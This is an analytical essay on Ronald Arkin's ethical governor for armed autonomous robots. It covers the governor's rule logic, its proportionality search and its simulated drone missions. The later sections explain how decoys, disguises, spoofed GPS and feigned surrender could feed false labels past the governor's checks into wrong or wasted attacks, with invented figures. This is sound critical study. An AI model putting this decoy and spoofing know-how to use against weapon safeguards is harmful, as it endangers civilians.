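# Arkin's ethical governor for lethal robots and its assumption of honest perception

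## What was Arkin's ethical governor, and how did it decide?

The ethical governor is a software component for armed robots. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed it and tested it in simulation with his students between 2006 and 2009. It sits between the program that controls a robot and the robot's weapons, and it lets a lethal action through only if the rules permit it and the robot's orders require it. The rules come mainly from the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law. Arkin intended the governor for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

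The governor works from a description of the scene produced by the robot's sensors and recognition software. Enemies try to make this description false by hiding their equipment, building dummies and disguising themselves. How much this weakens Arkin's idea depends on how the governor uses the description.

### A small Army grant

In 2006 Arkin, who directed Georgia Tech's Mobile Robot Lab, proposed a project on robot ethics to the US Army Research Office, which funds basic research for the Army. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he received $300,000 to spend one year surveying opinion, one designing a system, and one building and testing a prototype. He told the magazine the idea was "a hard sell". He had raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting on robotics and was surprised that nobody laughed him out of the room. The grant was far smaller than any he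 had received from the Defense Department before, and he thought its size might reflect the department's interest in the subject. He heard little or nothing back after submitting the work, and he could not say whether the military meant to use it.

The survey went to roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), Arkin's final report to the Army, summarised the answers. Fifty-six per cent of respondents objected to an autonomous robot taking human life in open warfare and covert operations. Sixty-six per cent wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier, and 59 per cent thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The typical respondent was an educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology,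 so the results are a poor guide to wider public opinion. They are consistent with the machine Arkin went on to design, which can decline to fire.

He set out that design in a technical report in 2007. Schneier (2008), in the post *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, recommended the 117-page report and quoted part of its conclusion, where Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". A working prototype of the governor followed two years later, and Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, described how it worked and what it did in two simulated missions. In May 2009 Arkin published the whole programme as a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

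Arkin told *The New York Times* in November 2008 that his research hypothesis was that intelligent robots could behave more ethically on the battlefield than humans currently can. The standard is the human soldier, so a robot could meet it and still make mistakes. The final report to the Army makes a more cautious claim, that the robots could "perhaps" act more humanely than people do under great stress. To refute Arkin, an opponent has to show that such a robot would kill the wrong person more often, or in worse ways, than the soldiers it replaces.

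Self-defence was one reason Arkin gave for expecting robots to behave better than human soldiers. Soldiers who kill civilians often explain that they believed they were in danger. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, a companion report from 2009, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argued that this excuse does not apply to a robot, so its makers can and should design it to put civilian lives above its own survival. They conceded that nobody could guarantee that a real weapon would do this.

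Arkin also used "autonomy" more narrowly than philosophers do. In a later chapter for the United Nations disarmament office, he defined lethal autonomy as the ability to attack a selected target without a human starting or confirming the attack. He added that a human stays in the loop at the highest level, since somebody has to give the robot its mission, as somebody gives a soldier his. The governor is autonomous in this sense, since people write the rules and choose the mission in advance, and the machine applies the rules on the spot.

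### The rules it had to apply

A commander who wants to hit an enemy column has several legal conditions to meet. The attack must serve a legitimate military purpose and use no more force than that purpose requires, which is the principle of military necessity. Whoever aims must tell lawful targets from civilians and from other protected people and objects, such as wounded soldiers, hospitals and religious buildings. Roboticists call this task target discrimination; lawyers call the duty to perform it distinction. Even against a lawful target, the principle of proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military gain. (The law also deals with deceiving an enemy: it permits ruses, such as camouflage, and forbids perfidy, such as a feigned surrender used to kill.)

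Rules of engagement are a military authority's orders on when, where and against whom force may be used. They can be much stricter than the law, and they change from one operation to the next.

Arkin also borrowed the principle of double intention from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. The medieval doctrine of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, as long as the attack is proportionate. Walzer thought this was too lenient, so his principle also requires the attacker to intend to limit civilian harm and to make an effort to do so. The governor applies this principle by searching through weapons and release points for a less harmful way to make the same attack. Arkin and colleagues expected this search to cover more options than a typical soldier would consider.

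The software encodes the laws of war as a standing list of prohibitions, and the rules of engagement as a list of obligations and further prohibitions for the current mission. It represents discrimination as a comparison of two numbers, proportionality as the search just mentioned, and the military necessity of hitting a particular kind of target as a grade from 1 to 5.

### From a proposed shot to a fired one

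The governor is named after the device that James Watt put on the steam engine to keep its speed within safe bounds. Arkin regarded the robot's controller as an engine that produces behaviour, and he wanted to keep that behaviour within ethical bounds. He and his co-authors described the governor as largely a bolt-on part and as a deliberate bottleneck that forces a second opinion before any lethal act. The wider architecture also had a controller with built-in ethical limits, an "ethical adaptor" that could change the robot's constraints after an unethical act, and a "responsibility advisor" that told human operators what they were answerable for.

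In the notation of the 2009 paper, ρ is the action that the controller proposes in a given situation and P<sub>l-unethical</sub> is the set of all unethical lethal actions. The governor must ensure that

ρ ∉ P<sub>l-unethical</sub>

for every action the robot carries out. If a proposed action falls inside the forbidden set, the governor replaces it with the null response, which means that no shot takes place. The governor never proposes an attack of its own. It can stop one, or alter the weapon and the point of release.

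The software needs facts to determine whether a proposal is unethical, and these start with perception. For each relevant thing in view, such as a candidate target, the perceptual system supplies a pair (p, λ), where p is a class, for instance "combatant" or "noncombatant", and λ is the certainty measure, the system's confidence that the thing belongs to that class. Each class has a threshold, τ, that λ must reach before the robot may act on the classification. People set these thresholds before the operation begins, to suit the mission. As an invented example, if τ for combatants is 0.9, a candidate target labelled (combatant, 0.95) is eligible for attack and one labelled (combatant, 0.8) is not. In the second case, the robot could manoeuvre for a better look and try again.

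The governor receives λ from the perceptual system along with the label and does not calculate it from the sensor readings. Arkin and his co-authors planned for a correction from the Global Information Grid, the US military's information network, which might hold other intelligence about the same target. They had not yet decided how to combine the two sources, but expected the method to be probabilistic.

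Next, a module called the evidence generator takes the output of perception, the proposed action, the boundaries of the mission area and any outside intelligence, and turns them into logical assertions: the target has been discriminated, the target is inside a designated kill zone, the target is close to a medical facility. It posts these on a shared store, the "evidence blackboard", and recomputes them each time the controller proposes an action. The prototype reasons in propositional logic, where a statement is either true or false, so degrees of confidence are lost at this step. Once a target counts as discriminated, the rules treat it the same way whether λ barely reached τ or was close to certainty.

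The governor checks these assertions against rules stored as records in a database, which Arkin calls constraints. The 2009 paper gives one constraint in full, roughly as follows.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
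| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Only the type and the last two lines affect the decision. The descriptions let a human read why the governor stopped or allowed an attack. Another field in the general format sorts constraints into classes, such as discrimination or proportionality, so that the software can apply them in order.

The robot stores constraints from the laws of war in long-term memory, and changing them requires special two-key permission. It stores constraints for the current mission in short-term memory. Before the robot sets off, the operator has to inspect each mission obligation, understand its justification and accept it by ticking a box. Arkin and colleagues designed this procedure so that a named person would be responsible for every possible reason for the robot to kill. The rules also specify kill zones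 and classes of target in advance.

With the evidence posted and the active constraints fetched, the decision runs in a fixed order.

1. The procedure continues only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a human has assumed responsibility.
2. The target must be sufficiently discriminated.
3. Every active prohibition must come out false. If a single one is true, the governor blocks the attack.
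4. At least one active obligation must come out true.
5. A search must find a weapon and a release point that violate no prohibition and keep the expected damage within the limit for this target.

The whole test fits on one line. Write D for "the target is sufficiently discriminated", F<sub>1</sub> to F<sub>m</sub> for the active prohibitions, O<sub>1</sub> to O<sub>n</sub> for the active obligations, and W for "an acceptable weapon and release point exist". Given the authority in step 1, the robot fires only if

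D ∧ ¬F<sub>1</sub> ∧ … ∧ ¬F<sub>m</sub> ∧ (O<sub>1</sub> ∨ … ∨ O<sub>n</sub>) ∧ W

is true.

Firing is therefore forbidden by default. If every obligation is removed, the bracket in the middle can never be true, so the robot never shoots, even at a lawful target. This is stricter than the law, which lets a soldier attack an enemy fighter without a specific order to do so. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan considered letting the robot fire on permission alone but decided against it. They made obligations the sole justification for lethal force, partly because an explicit obligation can be traced to whoever wrote it and whoever accepted it.

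The robot's response to a refusal depends on which test failed. If no obligation applies, the robot holds its fire and continues the mission. If a prohibition applies because a previously identified target has surrendered or been wounded, the target's status changes to non-combatant and the robot notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Any other prohibition leads to a report and a new plan, and the software passes on which constraint blocked the attack. The published procedure has no separate instructions for a target that fails the discrimination test.

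That second step, the threshold test, matters more than its one line suggests. The cultural-property rule in the table begins with TargetDiscriminated, so it comes out false for an unidentified figure beside a church, and a false prohibition does not block an attack. The threshold test protects the figure because it comes earlier and stops the procedure.

A human can also overrule the governor's decision in either direction. One override stops an attack, and Arkin compared it to a big red button for "don't shoot" in his interview with Communications of the ACM. The other lets an operator insist on an attack that the robot has refused. The responsibility advisor then explains the refusal, two people have to sign, and a message goes to military lawyers for review afterwards.

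### Choosing the weapon

The last step, the proportionality search, is the most elaborate part of the prototype. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy it. It discards positions that would violate a prohibition, such as one that puts a hospital inside the blast. For each remaining position, it estimates "carnage", a utilitarian tally of damaged buildings and of casualties among non-combatants, combatants and friendly forces. It keeps the position with the lowest figure. If that figure is too high for the military necessity of the target, or if no position was lawful, the search repeats with a less effective weapon. If it runs out of weapons, it returns a failure and the governor suppresses the attack.

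For the demonstrations the team gave a simulated drone a chain gun, Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs of two types, the GBU-12 and the GBU-38. These are the figures they published for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Effectiveness against the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to non-combatants | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
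| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The radius for non-combatants is always twice that for combatants, so the estimate counts civilians as casualties at some distances where it would count soldiers as safe. This builds some caution into the estimate.

A second table settles how much collateral damage is tolerable for a target of a given military necessity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

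| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor tolerates |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin and colleagues called both sets of values hypothetical, so it would be unfair to criticise them as a proposal for real operations. But the table's form matters whatever its values, because the law requires a commander to judge whether civilian harm is excessive in the circumstances. With the table, someone makes most of that judgement in advance by grading the target and deciding where low damage ends and medium damage begins, and the software only looks up the answer.

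As published, the search minimises harm only for the weapon it is considering. It returns a result as soon as it finds an acceptable release point for that weapon, without checking whether a smaller weapon would harm fewer people.

### Two simulated missions

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan ran the prototype in MissionLab, the laboratory's own software. According to the Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* page, MissionLab can execute high-level plans with real or simulated robots. A fixed-wing drone flew a set route on a "hunter-killer" mission, carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, with authority to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. It could attack only inside two designated kill zones, one containing a cemetery and the other a hospital and an apartment building. The team set military necessity at 2 because the area held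 no known high-priority targets.

They also made the controller deliberately aggressive, so that it proposed attacking every enemy target the perception system had identified. They noted that a fielded robot would probably have a more restrained controller, but this one guaranteed that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In the first mission, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. Perception identifies them as an enemy muster, and the controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator asserts that the target is within the kill zone, is discriminated, is close to a cultural landmark and is a muster. The constraint interpreter, the governor's reasoning engine, then checks the prohibitions. The one on cultural property applies when the target is discriminated and close to a cultural landmark. Both conditions are met, because the software counts a cemetery as a cultural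 landmark. The interpreter sends a suppression message to the "lethality permitter", the last gate before the weapons, and the drone resumes its mission. The planning software receives the name of the constraint that blocked the attack.

The governor spared the soldiers because of where they stood, not because they were holding a funeral. The paper's examples include no assertion about a funeral, and none was needed. If the same men had held the same ceremony in an open field inside the kill zone, the cultural-property rule would have come out false, and the governor would have moved on to its next test.

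In the second, harder mission, the drone finds an enemy convoy in the other kill zone, with the hospital a short distance to the west, the crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The controller again proposes an attack. This time no prohibition applies to the target itself, but the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does, so the governor searches for a weapon and a release point.

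The search begins with the most effective weapon, the GBU-12. One candidate release point would put the hospital within the radius of structural damage, and the software rules it out because the laws of war protect hospitals. No prohibition covers the apartment building, but damaging it would exceed the collateral damage allowed for a target of this grade. The search continues until it finds a release point from which the bomb spares both buildings. It cannot find one that removes all danger to non-combatants, and the one it chooses may kill whoever is in the taxi. The table permits low collateral damage at necessity 2, so the governor lets the attack proceed.

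Arkin and his co-authors presented this as the governor working correctly, and by its own rules it was. The outcome also shows how much those rules leave to the people who write them. If the convoy had been graded 1 instead of 2, the same table would have forbidden any attack that endangered the taxi. A grade of 5 would have permitted high collateral damage, and the apartment building would have lost its protection too. On the same invented figures, a Hellfire endangers non-combatants only within 20 feet. It might have spared the taxi, though with only a one-in-five chance of being effective against the convoy, but the routine did not try it because it had already found an acceptable use for the bomb.

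Both missions begin just after perception has correctly identified the target. The soldiers in the cemetery are enemy soldiers, the convoy is an enemy convoy, and the taxi is clearly a taxi. Arkin and his colleagues report no value of λ or τ for either run. They acknowledge that their research assumed accurate discrimination. The demonstrations show what the rules do when TargetDiscriminated is true and the target's label is correct, but not what they do when the governor receives a confident label that is wrong.

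## What did the design assume about perception, and what did it say about deception?

In their 2009 paper on the governor, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan called it "a major assumption of this research" that robots can discriminate targets accurately despite the fog of war, the uncertainty that comes from missing, late or noisy information in battle. They said they believed this was ultimately possible and cited a conference paper Arkin had published the year before for their reasons. Their architecture was meant to provide a basis for acting ethically on information about targets once a perception system had produced it.

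Arkin had been more apologetic in his 2007 report, where he called his assumption about the information available on the battlefield "perhaps naïve" and wrote that a lethal response to a misidentified situation is unacceptable. For most of the report, he nevertheless assumed that effective situation assessment exists, meaning that the robot can work out from its sensors what is going on around it. This was a reasonable way to divide the work, since nobody can test rules without some facts to apply them to. But it meant that preventing the error he had called unacceptable depended on a part of the robot he was not designing. His concluding summary, which Schneier quoted, lists the report's contributions, from philosophy and formalisms to design criteria and test scenarios, but does not include a method for recognising targets.

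Arkin was familiar with the problem of robot perception. A biographical note printed with an article he drew mainly from his 2009 book lists "action-oriented perception" among his research interests. In this approach, a robot extracts from its sensors only what its current task requires.

### What perception had to deliver

The 2009 paper assumes accurate discrimination "with associated uncertainty measures", so the perception system must name the correct class, and its certainty measure λ must be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is correct. If a calibrated system labels a hundred things "combatant" with a λ of 0.95, about ninety-five of them are combatants.

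The threshold τ depends on calibration for its meaning. If λ is calibrated, then in the long run

share of wrong identifications among those that pass ≤ 1 − τ.

With τ at 0.9, at most one in ten of the targets that pass the test would be a mistake. A commander who found this too many could raise τ to 0.99 and lower the limit to one in a hundred. Without calibration there is no such limit, and the commander cannot tell how many civilians raising τ will save. In the 2007 report, Arkin counted calculating λ for enemy combatants and choosing τ among the greatest perceptual challenges for an ethical battlefield robot.

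The governor also needs perception for more than the target itself:

| Information from perception | Use in the governor | Possible result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Class of the target, with λ | Threshold test, and rules about kinds of target | The robot attacks a civilian or spares an enemy |
| People and buildings nearby | Estimate of "carnage" for each weapon and release point | The robot accepts an attack that kills more civilians than it calculated |
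| Surrender or wounds | Change of status to non-combatant | The robot attacks someone who has stopped fighting, or spares someone who has not |

In the second simulated mission, the drone had clearly identified the taxi south of the convoy, so the software could count the taxi's occupants. If perception had missed the taxi, the software would not have counted them.

The planned correction from the Global Information Grid was one check on the robot's own sensors. It applied to candidate targets the controller had already designated for attack, so it could save a civilian the robot had mistaken for a fighter if the network had better information about that person.

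### Why Arkin expected perception to improve

Arkin accepted that humans find it hard to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones in the confusion of battle. He gave several reasons for expecting future robots to do this better than soldiers, but he did not claim that the robots of 2007 could do it.

One argument was that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait or move closer where a soldier might shoot out of fear. This is a good argument about how a robot should behave when it is in doubt. It supports better perception only indirectly, because the extra time allows a second look, which helps only if it can reveal something the first look missed.

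Arkin also expected engineers to develop sensors better suited to battlefield observation than human senses. Thermal cameras already show people in the dark, and radar works through smoke. But detecting a person is easier than determining that person's legal status. A farmer carrying a rifle to protect his animals and an insurgent carrying one to an ambush look much the same on a thermal camera. They differ in what they are doing and for whom, which a sharper image may not reveal.

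Arkin also emphasized that a robot could fuse reports from remote sensors and human intelligence, delivered over the Global Information Grid, faster than any soldier could before firing. How much this improves accuracy depends on whether the sources err independently. If two sources each misidentify one target in ten, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same target only once in a hundred cases. If both err for the same reason, the second source raises confidence without improving accuracy. Radar works in darkness that would make a camera useless, so fusion should work well against much of the fog of war.

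The remaining reasons concern human weakness. Robots need not feel anger or fear. Arkin thought they could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe and neglect whatever contradicts it. Researchers have blamed it in part for the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's instruments held information that contradicted the crew's belief, so the example strongly supports Arkin's point that people can misread adequate data. It does not show that a machine would have read the data correctly, since software can also contain a strong expectation about what it will find.

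Together these arguments make a decent case that a robot could be more patient and better informed than a frightened soldier. Only the arguments about sensors and fusion bear directly on recognition, and Arkin described both as future developments. He listed perceptual algorithms with superior target discrimination, especially for small arms, among the open research problems.

### Canning's proposal and the enemy's tricks

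Arkin also mentioned enemies who deliberately mislead a robot, most directly when he discussed a proposal by John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy research centre in Dahlgren, Virginia. Canning proposed that an armed robot could attack a missile launcher or a gun on its own, but would need a human decision before it attacked a person. If the man holding the gun died in the attack, Canning would count his death as incidental to the destruction of a lawful target.

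The proposal appeals to engineers because a type of weapon has a known shape and sometimes a known radio signal, and recognising one doesn't require judging a stranger's intentions. Militaries already had missiles that home in on enemy radar transmitters.

In the 2007 report, Arkin noted "spoofing and ruses" as a difficulty for this approach. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. Lawful ruses include decoys, objects made to be mistaken for military targets. An enemy who knows that robots attack launchers has reason to put up fake ones and disguise real ones.

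Arkin's governor has the same problem. Canning's robot acts on the label "weapon" and Arkin's acts on labels such as "combatant" and "enemy convoy", and an enemy can try to influence either kind of label. Restricting attacks to weapons may even leave the enemy less to exploit, because weapons have fixed physical features, unlike combatant status. Arkin's comment on Canning is good evidence that he knew about the problem.

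The 2007 report addresses deception partly through the rules it collects, which cover fighters who disguise themselves, human shields, and cultural property that an enemy misuses. They set out how to treat a deceiver once someone has detected the deception. A fighter who wears civilian clothes to get close to his victims remains a lawful target, but the governor can apply this rule only if a perception system labels him a combatant, which his disguise is meant to prevent. The rule against human shields forbids placing civilians around a gun, but the robot still has to recognise them as civilians.

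A church can lose its legal protection if soldiers use it as a firing position. The one constraint that Arkin and his colleagues printed in full in 2009 makes no exception for this and blocks any attack on a discriminated target near a cultural landmark. A gunner in the church tower could therefore use the rule as cover without deceiving anyone, unless an operator overrode the governor. This mistake at least errs toward restraint. The published decision procedure also errs toward restraint on surrender, since it has no step for checking whether a surrender is genuine.

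Arkin's instructions for doubtful cases come closer to a defence against deception. In the 2007 report, he adopted the maxim "first, do no harm" and took it to mean that the robot must not use lethal force without sufficient certainty. Ideally, several sources of evidence would support an identification. He also wanted strong evidence of hostility, more than possession of a weapon. He suggested that a robot could use tactics that are often too dangerous for soldiers, such as approaching a suspect, inspecting him, or otherwise forcing him to show his intentions.

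The 2009 paper includes a version of this idea, in which the robot could use special tactics to raise λ, but only when a potential target remains below the threshold. A crude disguise might produce a low λ and lead to a closer inspection, but a false target that looked real enough to pass the threshold would go straight on to the rules, and the paper describes no further inspection for it. The rest of the paper does not discuss enemies who try to mislead the robot with decoys, disguise or feigned surrender.

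### Robots that deceive

Arkin began studying deception by robots soon after the book appeared. In 2010 he and Alan Wagner, a colleague at Georgia Tech, reported experiments in which one robot hid from another. Coloured markers stood along the paths to three hiding places, and a robot that drove down a path would normally knock some over. The hider learned to knock over markers on one path and then hide somewhere else. The seeker used the fallen markers to infer where the hider had gone, and it searched the wrong place in about three-quarters of the trials. In the other trials, the hider failed to knock over the right markers.

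The seeker was in much the same position as the governor, because it applied a sensible rule to evidence that its opponent had manufactured. The experiment was small and artificial, so we can't infer anything about weapons from its success rate. But it does show that Arkin understood how one machine could exploit another's reliance on its sensors, and had studied the method in his own laboratory.

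Arkin, Ulam and Wagner also put deception in the title of a later overview, where they argued that robots must be made to keep to moral standards well beyond war, including when they look after old people and children. In such settings the concern is whether the robot itself is honest, which is separate from whether it can detect a lie.

In a 2013 article, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin became more specific about where he expected ethical autonomous weapons to work. He had in mind wars between states and narrow tasks such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone, and wrote that the weapons were not a short-term goal for the counterinsurgency campaigns of the day. He preferred a moratorium on deployment to a ban, since research might still show that such weapons could reduce civilian deaths.

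These limits make target discrimination easier, because a robot in a demilitarised zone should meet few civilians. They help less against deception, since state armies are the opponents most likely to have dummy tanks, electronic warfare units and staff officers who plan ruses.

### How far the charge holds

Read literally, Arkin's assumption already covers deception, so the design contains no contradiction. A perception system that stays accurate whatever an enemy does will recognise a dummy tank as a dummy and give the governor correct facts.

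Arkin's reasons for the assumption make it plausible that robots will one day cope with darkness, haste and scattered information better than soldiers do. But they are little ground for expecting a robot to detect deception by an opponent who has studied what it looks for, and the 2009 paper adds no argument on that point. Critics are also right that the two published missions could not test this, because they began with correct labels.

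Arkin named spoofing and ruses as a difficulty for Canning's proposal, but in the paper that presented the working governor he did not treat them as a difficulty for his own. That criticism is fair, though some broader ones are not. He did not conceal his assumption of honest perception or present existing sensors as adequate, and he required the robot to hold its fire when in doubt. It would also be wrong to call the rules defective because a false label can defeat them, since he had said that they depended on accurate labels.

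## Why is a deceiving enemy a harder problem than the fog of war?

A perception system can give the governor a wrong label because its data are poor, because the object or scene is unfamiliar, or because an enemy has deliberately caused the mistake. Dust, vibration, darkness or a late message can make the data poor. Engineers call this noise, and it makes up much of the fog of war. Unfamiliar things, such as a lorry model missing from the training pictures, a motorcycle lying on its side or the first snow of the winter, can cause mistakes even in clear weather. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight glinting on clouds for incoming American missiles. The conditions were unfamiliar, and no enemy had caused the error.

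Deception depends on the robot's rules, while noise and honest novelty do not. A deceiver tries to produce the particular errors that help him under those rules. Snow settles on tanks and ambulances alike, and would do so even if the law gave ambulances no protection. If a commander deleted the obligation to attack enemy convoys, the haze over the road would stay the same, but the enemy would lose a reason to build fake convoys.

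Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described the same difference with two devils. In a passage quoted in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, he asks whether the scientist is up against the Augustinian devil, which is only the absence of order, or the Manichaean devil, a force opposed to order that plays poker and readily bluffs. Fog is an Augustinian opponent, while an enemy commander is a Manichaean one.

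Unfamiliar conditions can cause as many deaths as deception the first time they occur, and a classifier can be very confident about something it has never seen. Deception is harder to correct for afterwards because an enemy, unlike the weather, can adapt to the correction. Engineers who find that snow confuses their classifier can add snowy pictures to its training data. If they do the same with decoys, the enemy can alter the decoys. Large recognition networks may need days of training on huge collections of data, plus fresh tests before anyone should trust them with a weapon, so the enemy may be able to change his decoys faster than the engineers can change the classifier.

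### What λ means when the enemy picks the inputs

Calibration depends on the population of cases. A λ that matched the share of correct labels in the engineers' tests will match it on the battlefield only if the vehicles there resemble the ones in the tests and come in similar proportions. Bad weather may make the battlefield cases differ from the tests, and engineers can measure by how much, but an enemy who picks the inputs will make them differ deliberately.

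An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A robot patrols an area that contains 100 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones. Its classifier accepts 95 per cent of the military vehicles as targets and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of the civilian ones. That makes 97 accepted vehicles, of which 95 are real targets:

95 ÷ (95 + 2) = 95 ÷ 97 ≈ 98%

Suppose that λ averages about 98 per cent for these vehicles, so that it matches the facts. The enemy now adds 300 decoys, and the classifier accepts 90 per cent of them, or 270. The number of accepted vehicles rises to 367, and the number of real targets among them stays at 95:

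95 ÷ (95 + 2 + 270) = 95 ÷ 367 ≈ 26%

λ still reports about 98 per cent. The software calculates it from the appearance of each vehicle, and the decoys look like military vehicles. None of its readings shows that the population has changed.

The damage comes mainly from the resemblance and much less from the number of extra vehicles. If 300 more civilian cars had driven into the area instead, the classifier would have accepted 2 per cent of them, or six. Of the 103 vehicles accepted in total, 95, or 92 per cent, would have been real targets. A change in the surroundings that isn't meant to deceive affects a good classifier in roughly this way, and λ would be only a little too high.

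In general, let m, c and d be the numbers of military vehicles, civilian vehicles and decoys, and let a<sub>m</sub>, a<sub>c</sub> and a<sub>d</sub> be the shares of each that the classifier accepts. Then

share of real targets = m·a<sub>m</sub> ÷ (m·a<sub>m</sub> + c·a<sub>c</sub> + d·a<sub>d</sub>).

The engineers can measure a<sub>m</sub> and a<sub>c</sub> before the war. The enemy chooses d, and by improving his decoys he also influences a<sub>d</sub>.

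The 90 per cent acceptance rate is a high estimate, and the enemy may not be able to afford 300 convincing decoys. But at the same acceptance rate, even about a hundred decoys, roughly one for each real vehicle, would reduce the share of real targets to half.

Additional sensors help if a decoy imitates only one property of the real thing. A painted canvas tank may look real on camera but will look cold to a thermal sensor. A decoy that also has a heat source and the right radar reflection can mislead the camera, thermal sensor and radar together, because its builder designed it to cause the same error in all three.

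In the example, the classifier wrongly accepts two civilian vehicles with or without the decoys, so the decoys do not make it worse at recognising a civilian car. Their immediate effect is to waste weapons. The drone in Arkin's demonstrations carried six missiles and bombs. If it used one on each accepted vehicle, the decoys would reduce the number aimed at real targets from nearly all six to one or two. They also lead to harm when civilians are near them.

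### Why a higher threshold may not help

A commander who notices the wasted weapons might raise the threshold τ so that the robot attacks only the highest-scoring vehicles. This spares most civilian cars, which tend to score low, but it doesn't reduce the share of attacks wasted on decoys that score like real vehicles, because each increase in τ excludes the same proportion of both. The figures below continue the invented example.

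| Setting of τ | Military vehicles accepted, of 100 | Civilian vehicles accepted, of 100 | Decoys accepted, of 300 | Real share without decoys | Real share with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 2 | 270 | 98% | 26% |
| Higher | 76 | 1 | 216 | 99% | 26% |
| Highest | 38 | 0 | 108 | 100% | 26% |

At the highest setting, the robot would score perfectly on every test without decoys. With decoys, nearly three-quarters of its attacks would still be wasted, and it would miss 62 of the 100 real vehicles. The last column stays the same because once the civilian term in the formula is close to zero, only the ratio of a<sub>d</sub> to a<sub>m</sub> matters, and raising τ doesn't change that ratio.

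The result depends on the quality of the decoys. If they were crude, and the higher τ let through only 30 of them instead of 216, then 76 of the 107 accepted vehicles would be real, or 71 per cent, and raising τ would make sense. But if the enemy also camouflaged his real vehicles and left the decoys in plain view, the real vehicles could score lower than the decoys. Raising τ would then remove the real vehicles first and make the robot's choices worse.

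The operators might instead discover the decoys and correct λ to 26 per cent. No sensible τ is that low, so the robot would stop attacking such vehicles, including the hundred real ones. Wiener's comparison with poker also covers this case. In the passage in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, he credits John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, with the point that bluffing can win with a weak hand and also stops an opponent from trusting what the player's bets seem to show. Decoys similarly protect real tanks by making it doubtful that any given tank is real.

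Arkin wanted the robot to use lethal force only when it was sufficiently certain, so by his standard a robot that stops firing here has behaved well, even though the enemy has achieved its aim. The people who set τ before each mission would also have a strong reason to lower it, because a robot that never attacks a tank is of little use to them.

### Where each false label leads

A deceiver can lead the governor's decision procedure to a wrong answer in three directions.

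An enemy can make lawful targets look protected so that the robot spares them. An ammunition lorry may carry a red cross, or a tank may have the heat signature of a bus. If perception labels the tank a bus, the robot never counts it as a discriminated enemy target, and the procedure stops at the threshold test. If perception recognises the tank but wrongly reports a hospital beside it, a prohibition applies and blocks the attack.

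The governor responds to a surrender by calling friendly forces to take a prisoner, so a feigned surrender also sends human soldiers towards an armed man.

An enemy that disguises its tanks as buses can endanger civilians later, even if the robot spares the tanks. Once the robot's owners learn of the disguise, they may change the recognition software so that it also accepts the heat pattern of a bus as military. The software then classifies real buses as military vehicles, even though the governor's rules haven't changed and even if neither side intended an attack on a bus.

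Decoys have the opposite purpose, which is to draw fire. If a decoy convoy looks real enough, the robot labels it "enemy convoy" with a high λ. The decoy passes the threshold test, and in open country no prohibition applies. The obligation to attack enemy convoys evaluates to true, so the robot searches for a weapon and ends up wasting a missile on cheap material.

The worst results come from making protected people or objects look military. An enemy might do this because a robot's attack on civilians would embarrass its owners, and an armed group might do it to get a rival's people killed. Suppose the perception system mistakes a column of buses for an enemy convoy and reports a λ above the threshold τ. No prohibition applies, because no hospital or church is near, and the obligation does apply. The governor then authorises an attack on civilians, even though every check has given the correct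 answer for a real convoy.

The proportionality search might not protect the passengers either. It estimates harm to combatants and non-combatants separately. If perception has labelled the vehicles as an enemy convoy, the software will presumably treat the people inside as combatants. Their deaths would then not count as collateral damage, so even the strictest row of the table, which tolerates no collateral damage for a target with a military necessity of 1, could permit the attack.

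An enemy can also mislead the robot about where it is, without disguising the target. The evidence generator combines what the robot perceives with the boundaries of the mission area, so it depends on accurate locations. If spoofed satellite navigation signals shift the robot's estimate of its position, a target outside a kill zone may appear to be inside it, or a hospital on the map may appear farther away than it is. The governor could then derive false assertions even if the labels "convoy" and "hospital" were both correct.

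### The convoy demonstration with a decoy convoy

Arkin's second simulated mission is easy to rerun on paper with decoys in place of the enemy vehicles. The hospital, apartment building and taxi stay where they were, and the military necessity is still 2. The decoys are assumed to be good enough for perception to label them an enemy convoy with a λ above τ.

Every assertion and calculation is then the same as in the original mission. The governor again selects the release point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and the robot drops the bomb.

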